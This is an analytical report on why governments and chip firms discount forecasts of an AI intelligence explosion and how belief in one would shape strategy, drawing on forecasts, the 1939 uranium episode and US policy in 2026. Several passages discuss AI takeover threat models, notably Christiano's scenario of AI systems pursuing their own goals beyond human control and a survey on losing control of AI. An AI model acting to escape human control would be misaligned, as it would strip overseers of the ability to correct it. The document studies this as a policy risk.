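# Whether Governments and Chipmakers Act on Forecasts of an Intelligence Explosion, and How Belief in One Would Change Strategy

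## What the question is and which beliefs matter

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI improves AI, sharply speeding up progress. In 2026, leaders of the top AI companies warned that one might be only a year or a few years away. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, that AI could conceivably set off a rapid series of advances in its own basic training methods as soon as 2027. He asked the industry to agree on limits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* discussed his essay alongside an earlier call to "pace the frontier" from Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

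Most governments and suppliers still treated the explosion as one possibility among many. The 27 leaders of the European Union met in Dublin that same month for their first summit on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, was due to tell them that AI might surpass people within 18 months. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), a preview of the meeting, reported that the leaders were coming mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, and that a dispute over peace talks in Ukraine threatened to take up the day. The White House had accords under which AI companies agreed to draw up safety standards. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, had said in September that Hinton's 10% figure for the risk of human extinction was "not grounded on science".

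This report asks why governments and chipmakers discount forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and whether a government that believed them would have reason to attack a rival, threaten to attack, race, slow down or negotiate. Both answers depend on what leaders believe about AI, which may differ from what is true. If takeoff is a year away but no head of government thinks so, policy will not change. Two nuclear powers that each think the other is about to reach takeoff could go to war even if it is decades away.

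### The terms and the feedback loop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The exact threshold varies. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) requires AI to match humans in most economically useful cognitive work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets a higher threshold, requiring AI to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Some researchers avoid the term. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A "rapid" takeoff lasts months or a few years. People who expect a rapid takeoff usually do so because they expect an intelligence explosion.

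The loop starts when a company trains a model that can do the work of the company's own researchers: propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment, and read the result. The company runs many copies at once, and they find training methods that produce a better model on the same computers. The company then uses the better model in place of the old one. Boaz Barak of OpenAI gave a shorter version, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*: a number measures how good a model is, clever ideas improve the number, and better models are better at having clever ideas.

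MacAskill and Moorhouse give the growth rates behind the argument as of early 2025. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computation used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Improvements after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to computing power growing more than thirtyfold a year. They have little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share of it. If AI's contribution grows tenfold, the total rises by 9% when AI starts at 1% of the effort, but becomes five and a half times as large when AI starts at half. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the result to be a century of technological progress in under a decade, a pace at which, they point out, the Cuban Missile Crisis would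 have lasted 31 hours.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year and each round doubles the speed of research. If every round needs the same amount of research, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole infinite series takes two years. If each round needs twice as much research as the last, every round takes a year. If each needs three times as much, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better.

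In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent researchers into Anthropic to examine private data. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That is large, but a constant 1.7 would only mean a year's progress every seven months, whereas an explosion requires the multiplier to keep rising. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part outsiders would most want to check.

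### Four beliefs that people run together

People who argue about whether a leader "believes in" an intelligence explosion often mean several beliefs at once. The first is that takeoff is near and will be fast. The second is that whoever gets there first will be able to impose its will on everyone else. The third is that the lead would last long enough to use. The fourth is that the leader's own government can change the outcome.

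Many informed people accept that AI could progress rapidly but doubt that it would bring great power. The economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and members of the public how rapid AI progress would affect the economy. According to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year, even in the rapid case. Growth is an imperfect proxy for power, since a country could gain a crippling cyberweapon without an economic boom, but a finance minister who shares the majority's view has little reason to see AI as a bid for world domination.

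The state that builds the AI also might not be the one that gains power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, fears that AI systems would take power for themselves. A leader who shares that fear, along with his view of how fast AI will advance, would not expect to gain power by building it first.

The forecasters themselves give reasons to doubt that an American lead would last. Lifland and colleagues, who expect the explosion very soon, also think China could probably steal the recipe for training the AI involved, and perhaps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano has the same worry about theft. If they are right, an American lead that looks like a year might be only weeks.

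A government leader can fully believe a forecast of superintelligence and still look from outside as if she never did. For example, the prime minister of a mid-sized country with no leading AI company might be convinced by her science adviser that AI will automate AI research in 2027 and reach superintelligence in 2028. She might also think of superintelligence as something like electricity, enormously useful but not a means of conquest, and expect the methods to leak to a dozen countries within months. If she also knows that nothing her government does will alter what happens in San Francisco or Beijing, she might only arrange for her civil service to buy access to the new systems.

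Dramatic action is hard to justify if it depends on all four beliefs. If a leader gives takeoff within three years a 60% chance, and each of the other three beliefs a one-in-three chance given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.6 × 1/27, or about 2%. A race to be first requires roughly all four. Slowing down to avoid losing control of AI requires only the beliefs about speed, influence and the danger of the technology, so it makes sense even if no state could ever turn a lead into dominance.

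### How far the forecasts diverge

Even on speed alone, informed people's forecasts at the end of 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because of real disagreement and partly because they are forecasting different events.

Christiano gave the starkest warning, in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals, control what happens on Earth, and could no more be stopped by a president than the US military could be by a private citizen. This would require both powerful AI and a failure to control it. Christiano has no quantitative model behind the forecast. He puts the odds near even only if developers take the fastest and easiest path,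 and hopes they are much lower in practice. His figures in September were 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), so by "high risk" he probably doesn't mean "more likely than not".

Christiano separately forecasts about a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year. His timelines have shortened considerably. The notes to an earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, list them as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

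Pachocki's forecast in the OpenAI essay is narrower and concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. OpenAI tracks this with log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text held back from training, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another, and Pachocki reasons that the same sudden change could happen in pretraining research. He gives no date for AGI.

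In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The figures describe past progress at one company, and the cause of the acceleration is disputed. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That seems a serious rival explanation, and it fits OpenAI's account fairly well. The curve is therefore good evidence that progress is fast but weaker evidence that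 AI is now driving its own improvement.

Lifland and colleagues forecast the loop itself. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a panel's forecasts for a much broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

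The panel's median of 2050 means that most of its members do not expect an explosion to begin in 2027, because AI would then presumably outdo the best people in every occupation within a few years. This holds even though "every occupation" is a demanding standard, and a company could automate its own research long before AI outdid the best judges and schoolteachers. The panel answered in April and May, however, before METR's work at Anthropic and the run of mathematical results in the autumn.

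Recent track records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, though AI experts did too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap between forecasts and workplace performance is widening. He has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. A minister who wants to wait can still cite respectable people, though fewer than a year ago.

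### What counts as acting on a belief

In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. Negele and colleagues quote her and find that Europe is unprepared, with about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and a limited understanding of what the leading companies are doing.

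Speeches are weak evidence that a government or company is acting on a belief. A better test is whether it makes a sacrifice that would make no sense without that belief. The Commission's promise to mobilise €200 billion for AI fails this test, because anyone who thinks AI is merely an important industry would want the same thing. OpenAI gave up some secrecy when it published its training record, since competitors can now see where it stands, but the essay also won the company a good deal of praise. As Zvi notes, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier does not describe the company's own development or release timelines. Securities lawyers would want such a sentence in the document whatever Amodei believes, so it is weak evidence that he doesn't mean what he says.

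A government would come closer to passing this test if it held back its own best AI company for a year while a rival caught up, or paid for security so strict that it slowed the company's research. It would pass most clearly if it launched a preventive attack on a rival's data centres, using force now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later.

Failing the test does not prove that a government disbelieves in a rapid takeoff, since the prime minister with no AI company fails it too. A government could also pass without being certain of takeoff, because even a one-in-ten chance might justify spending a great deal on precautions. Spending or sacrifice shows belief when it goes well beyond what the same government would accept if it thought takeoff was decades away.

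## Why governments discount forecasts of rapid AI progress

A forecast of an intelligence explosion usually reaches a head of government through a chain of people, most of whom have some reason to tone it down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher at an AI company gives a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion within two years. A civil servant who can't check the claim cuts the figure by a third. A colleague cuts the result by another third because the researcher owns shares in the company. Three more officials do the same in turn, one because other experts disagree, one because the forecast sounds like science fiction, and one because it isn't her department's job. The head of government hears 4%. Each discount is reasonable by itself, but together they may count the same doubt several times. For example, the first civil servant may also have distrusted the figure because of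 the shares.

### Where the forecast loses force

Officials can't directly check how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is the claim that matters most. The best evidence is internal data on productivity and code changes, and the companies own it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, add that nobody can score forecasters on AGI because it hasn't arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which the experts' forecasts looked just like the non-experts'. People who work with AI can also misjudge how much it helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but officials should still ask who measured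 the gain when they hear that AI has doubled a company's research speed.

Outsiders can see some of the evidence behind these forecasts. Data centres and their funding are hard to hide, and Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing and investment as robust signals, but specific dates as weak ones. Outsiders can sometimes get access to an AI company too, as METR did at Anthropic. That access helps a government only if someone on its staff can understand METR's findings and recognise what the redactions leave out.

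The people best placed to forecast AI progress also profit when others believe their forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, published a long series of essays that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He launched an AGI investment fund at the same time, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Lindsay (2025), a security scholar, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that AI companies gain even when they call for regulation, because regulation burdens smaller competitors, and that defence contractors gain from talk of a Chinese victory. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero.

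AI companies have products to sell, which is a good reason to give their forecasts little weight, but not to believe the opposite. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have no AI to sell, and their median date is 2047. That is two decades later than the companies' dates, but still hard to reconcile with Lindsay's figure of zero.

Officials who consult experts on AI will find them divided. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three camps, which think AI is overhyped, like cryptocurrency; a powerful but normal technology that will spread over decades, like electricity; or a possible actor in its own right, like an alien species. Each camp therefore interprets the same new result differently. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different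 conclusions. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded, so officials can cite the same experts for very different dates. In one survey they cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

Officials often treat disagreement among experts as a reason to expect a late date, but it is a reason to consider a wide range of dates. If half the experts say 2028 and half say 2050, a government that plans only for 2050 will be unprepared if the first half is right. All three camps could support inexpensive measures, such as better testing and more technically trained officials. The disagreement matters for expensive measures, such as stopping a company's largest training run.

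Governments also discount these forecasts because of how they sound. Lindsay compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end times, and a civil servant who warns of a godlike machine in a briefing risks her reputation. Risk-planning rules can also exclude such forecasts, even when nobody ridicules them. According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the officials who compile Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leave out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that they judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Under the two-year rule, an intelligence explosion forecast for 2030 would not qualify until 2028. Even then, officials would have to estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened.

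Even officials who believe a warning can prepare poorly if they plan for the version of the danger they already know. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the plans failed to anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19.

A lack of precedent is weak evidence that something won't happen. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) cites the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take. This is a fair point, but it is easy to pick out the right trends afterwards, and a government can't plan seriously for every strange possibility.

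Even if officials believe a warning, some agency still has to take charge of it. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. They described the government's efforts as fragmented and focused mostly on existing systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Agencies also move more slowly than AI companies, four of which released major models within 25 days in late 2025.

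One remedy is an "if-then commitment", in which officials agree in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, a named agency will take a certain step, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. Sarma and colleagues are wary of relying on such commitments. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically, partly because people dispute what a milestone means when it arrives. A commitment would probably work best if it came with a budget and legal powers, so that doing nothing would require a decision.

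Cost is the most political reason for delay. A start-up that would have to pay for compliance can complain to its representative, but the people a precaution would save in 2030 can't lobby for it because they don't know who they are. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, the physicist Leo Szilard describes a June 1940 meeting in Washington where a group of physicists met to discuss spending about half a million dollars on uranium research. The chairman opened by announcing that the group would dissolve after the meeting, because Congress might investigate if the government spent the money and no chain reaction followed, and it would be awkward that several of the advisers were foreigners or recent citizens. Uranium work in the United States stalled for six months.

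Fear of blame can also lead governments to act. Sarma and colleagues note that after a disaster everyone can see who failed to prepare, but nobody can count the inventions that a bad regulation prevented, so governments might even do too much. But this fear only motivates politicians who expect the disaster to happen while they are still in office.

### The uranium warning of 1939

The six-month standstill was one of many delays in the best-known case of scientists warning a government about a new technology. In January 1939 Szilard learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. He saw that this might release neutrons, which might sustain a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. The forecast sounded like science fiction, and Szilard thought at once of the novelist H. G. Wells, who had written about such things.

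Enrico Fermi, the most eminent physicist involved, answered "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

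In March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Szilard assumed that support would now be easy to find. Fermi briefed a Navy committee, but the only result was a telephone call. A Navy adviser couldn't judge the physics, so he called another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

Albert Einstein then signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Department of Energy history, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe. The Library of Congress (2020) adds that Sachs feared the letter would be overlooked and kept it until he could get a meeting. Roosevelt worried about the money at first, but by breakfast the next day he agreed the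 matter was worth exploring.

Most of the delay came after Roosevelt agreed to act. At the new committee's first meeting, the Army's representative said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that morale won wars. The committee promised $6,000, which arrived the following spring. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and that spring. The scientists share the blame, since Fermi turned to cosmic rays while he waited for the money. The Nuclear Museum dates the official shift from research to development to 1941, and the full-scale effort began that December, 28 months after the date on Einstein's letter.

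This story, popular with people who expect an intelligence explosion, only partly fits their case. Szilard could test a central claim in an afternoon, but no comparable experiment exists for an intelligence explosion. He also had much less to gain. When Columbia University finally hired him for the project, he chose a low salary in case it came to nothing. He needed the government because hardly anyone else would fund the work, whereas AI companies have private money and will carry on whether or not officials take notice.

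The warning was also only half right, because Szilard was correct about the physics but Germany never came close to a bomb. According to OSTI, Roosevelt approved the research because he could not risk Hitler having one alone. People remember Szilard because the bomb worked and tend to forget warnings that came to nothing, so officials can't learn from his case how often to believe a worried scientist.

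### When waiting is the better choice

A patient with a 10% chance of death has good reason to be alarmed, as Rabi said, but might still put off a risky operation if test results are due next week. Governments face a similar choice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeats an earlier warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

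An example with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. A precaution costs 100 and would fully avert a loss of 2,000 that has a 10% chance of happening. A government that acts now saves 200 on average, for a net gain of 100.

A government that waits spends nothing unless it sees a reliable sign that the danger is real. Let r be the chance that, if the danger is real, the sign comes early enough to act on. If it does, the government spends 100 to avert a loss of 2,000, a gain of 1,900. Since the danger has a 10% chance of being real, waiting is worth 0.1 × r × 1,900, or 190r. Acting now is worth 0.1 × 2,000 − 100, or 100, so waiting is better if r is more than 100/190, or about 0.53.

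Both options beat ignoring the problem, but which is better depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of the loss is 20%, acting now is worth 300 and waiting is worth 380r, so r must exceed 0.79 for waiting to be better. If the chance is 5%, acting now is worth nothing on average, and waiting is better for any r above zero. The example also assumes that the precaution costs the same later. If a rushed version costs 500, waiting at the original 10% chance is worth only 150r, so r must exceed 0.67 for waiting to be better.

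A faster takeoff lowers r, which weakens the case for waiting. A response as slow as that of Roosevelt's government, which took 28 months, would leave time to spare if five years separated the first clear sign from superintelligence, but would be useless if only six months did. The sign might also appear inside a company, where no official would see it. Waiting for proof is therefore consistent for an official who expects a slow takeoff, but not for one who expects takeoff to last only months, unless she thinks nothing her government does would help.

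This also suggests a third option, paying for better warning. Suppose r is 0.4, so that plain waiting is worth 76. If the government spends 5 on inspectors and on emergency powers that it can use quickly, and this raises r to 0.7, waiting is worth 133 minus 5, or 128, which is better than either plain waiting or acting now. A minister can accept this argument even if she thinks the forecasters are probably wrong, so it is more persuasive than most of their other arguments.

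### Whether governments will wake up suddenly

Aschenbrenner thinks governments will abruptly stop discounting these forecasts. In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and the core researchers to move to a secure site. He compares this to the US response to Covid-19. Almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously in late February 2020, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects the trigger for AI to be either a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems unaided, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the laboratories.

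Writers on AI safety forums add that the government already has much of the power it would need. Export-control law and the Defense Production Act could let it demand information or restrict a company quickly, and officials could start with an informal visit that would not make the news. National security staff are also used to thinking about shifts in power, and might recognize the significance of rapid AI progress well before elected politicians do.

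The comparison with Covid is limited. By the middle of March 2020 anyone could count the patients in hospital, and governments could order closures, an old and simple remedy. An intelligence explosion might put no one in hospital, and experts might disagree about what they had seen. Aschenbrenner expects a scientific consensus to form first, as it did for the atomic bomb. But physicists could settle their argument by experiment, and the three camps on AI have not agreed on an experiment that would settle theirs.

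He also concedes that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", so the awakening he predicts could come too late to matter. In the example, a sudden awakening justifies waiting only if it is more likely than not to come in time.

His forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong, though in December 2026 the leading companies were still separate and competing. The American record of 2026 is a first test of his view. The best evidence for it would be a government adopting emergency powers or a very large appropriation within weeks of a demonstration that alarmed specialists but hurt nobody. If months of hearings and voluntary standards followed instead, that would count against his view. If governments acted quickly but only after many people had died, he would be right that they can move fast but wrong that AI capability alone is enough to make them do so.

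## What the US government believes and has done

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. By early July President Trump had ordered a review system for the most powerful models, and his administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its best ones for nearly three weeks. By September the urgency had faded, at least at the top, and Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. In early December Congress still had not passed a law on advanced AI. The government has not ignored the subject, but its response falls well short of the sudden awakening that Aschenbrenner predicted.

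### What officials believe

Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that a reporter asked Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said he had none, except that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win. That week he also said "We'll always have something to stop them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. In the "HOAX" post on 14 September, he added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

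Trump does seem to accept one of the four beliefs, that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said later that month, adding that he expected no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. He may not mean it literally, since in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the runner-up gets nothing.

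Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, spoke to Trump privately and concluded that he was "not really dug in" on AI guardrails. In *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026), Thune says Trump was reacting to "paranoia and noise" and would rather have companies work out the safeguards than Congress. Thune wanted to pass a bill, so he had a reason to portray the president as persuadable. Thune himself thinks the threats are real but that some people are fear-mongering, and we can infer little from that about how fast he expects AI to advance.

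Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is reputed to be the cabinet member most worried about AI. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates White House cybersecurity policy, were the most concerned about an unchecked intelligence explosion, and that most of the administration was "accelerationist". This account comes from one unnamed person whose industry has a stake in the outcome. In public, Bessent mostly talks about banks. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that he took up AI after financial institutions warned that advanced models could expose systems such as Fedwire, through which banks moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in September that AI must not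 fall into the hands of adversaries, but did not address the pace of progress.

Both men may believe more than they say. Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy job at the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials have "a fear of getting ahead of the president".

A confidential survey avoids some of this problem. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They answered more than 70 questions, including when they expect AGI-like systems, how likely they think AI is to operate outside human control within ten years, and how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

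Sixty-three percent of them expect AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence roughly five years later. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Among those who answered both questions on catastrophe, 61% put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable.

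The respondents have had security careers, but their answers don't show that the national security establishment expects an intelligence explosion. More than 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical officials. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. Five years from AGI to superintelligence is also slower than the explosion company leaders describe, and would leave time for at least one presidential election.

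The respondents also don't seem to equate losing control of AI with disaster. Although 87% gave at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control, only one in four gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. If everyone answered both questions, at least 62% put the chance of losing control at 10% or more and the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Misuse by adversaries ranked among the top three threats for 72% of respondents, and humans gradually ceding agency to AI did for 39%.

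The respondents' most worrying answer for policy may be that the government has no mechanism for acting on a sign of lost control, even if one appeared. In the earlier example about waiting, this means r is low, because a warning that nobody can act on doesn't count as coming in time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also found that the government can't verify what AI companies tell it.

### What the executive branch has done

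In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that earlier drafts made the review mandatory and allowed 90 days. The National Security Agency sets a classified benchmark that determines which models qualify, and the Treasury runs a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Models that anyone can download are exempt, which Sanger and Volz consider a loophole. The order is not evidence that officials expect a takeoff, because a government could want all of this even if it thought AI would never get better than Mythos.

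The suspension of Anthropic's models was much more forceful. On 12 June the government used its existing export-control powers to cut off every foreign national's access to two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute had just asked experts and superforecasters when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. It is debatable whether a ban on foreigners' access counts, but the government acted sooner than the panel expected.

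The administration was also quarreling with Anthropic, which it had banned from the Pentagon in February, so personal hostility may explain some of the order's severity. But Mueller notes a report that officials also asked OpenAI to limit a release, so the quarrel doesn't fully explain the order. Still, a government that expected an intelligence explosion would care at least as much about what Anthropic's own staff were doing with the models as about foreign customers. The order fits a fear of hacking tools better than a fear of takeoff. Three weeks is also a small sacrifice compared with holding back a leading company for a year.

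Trump took a gentler approach on 29 September, when he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee these measures, but they did not promise to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself. On 3 December, officials and companies agreed that the companies would have external auditors by the end of the year and that each board would carry out a first compliance review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

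On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change required almost no money or effort, so it is weak evidence that anyone expects superintelligence. Days later he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

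The clearest case of the US government planning for AGI by name is a defence act that Congress passed in December 2025, which tells the secretary of defense to establish an AI Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) lists a deadline of 1 April 2026 for setting it up, quarterly meetings, and a report to Congress due by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain that its members are supposed to assess where AI is heading, study what adversaries are doing, and write policy for evaluating and governing AGI. But a committee takes few resources, so even someone who gave AGI a 5% chance could support it.

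The Pentagon puts most of its effort into using the AI it already has. Its January 2026 strategy is subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's auditors, counts 378 uses of AI across the department, including software that picks out objects in video. It also finds that the office responsible for safe and ethical use has trouble with staffing and coordination.

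One official proposal came close to requiring belief in both early AGI and a large first-mover advantage. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for AI in defence procurement. Two years later Congress had not created such a programme, and private companies were still doing the work, mostly with private money. Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but its purpose is to apply AI to science at the Energy Department's laboratories, not to reach AGI first.

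The administration has also tightened its controls on chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. The rule sacrifices some American firms' sales, but the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022. Anyone who expects AI to matter to military power over the next 20 years could favour restricting these rentals. An official who expected takeoff by 2028 would have wanted to restrict them much earlier, since nobody can take back the computing power that Chinese companies have already used.

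In *Import AI 473* (Clark 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the American approach as mostly "acceleration". He takes the term from a RAND paper on superintelligence strategy, which recommends that the government spend money now to keep its options open, for example on ways to verify agreements and on emergency plans. Clark compares current policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. That is a little unfair given the June order, and the classified parts of the review system may be stricter than they look from outside. But a secret plan for takeoff would probably need money and legal powers that only Congress can grant, and Congress would have to debate at least some of the plan in public.

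### When companies asked for limits

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. Sanger and Volz say it deliberately echoes Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Unlike most of the government's own measures, this request makes little sense unless the signatories take the feedback loop seriously.

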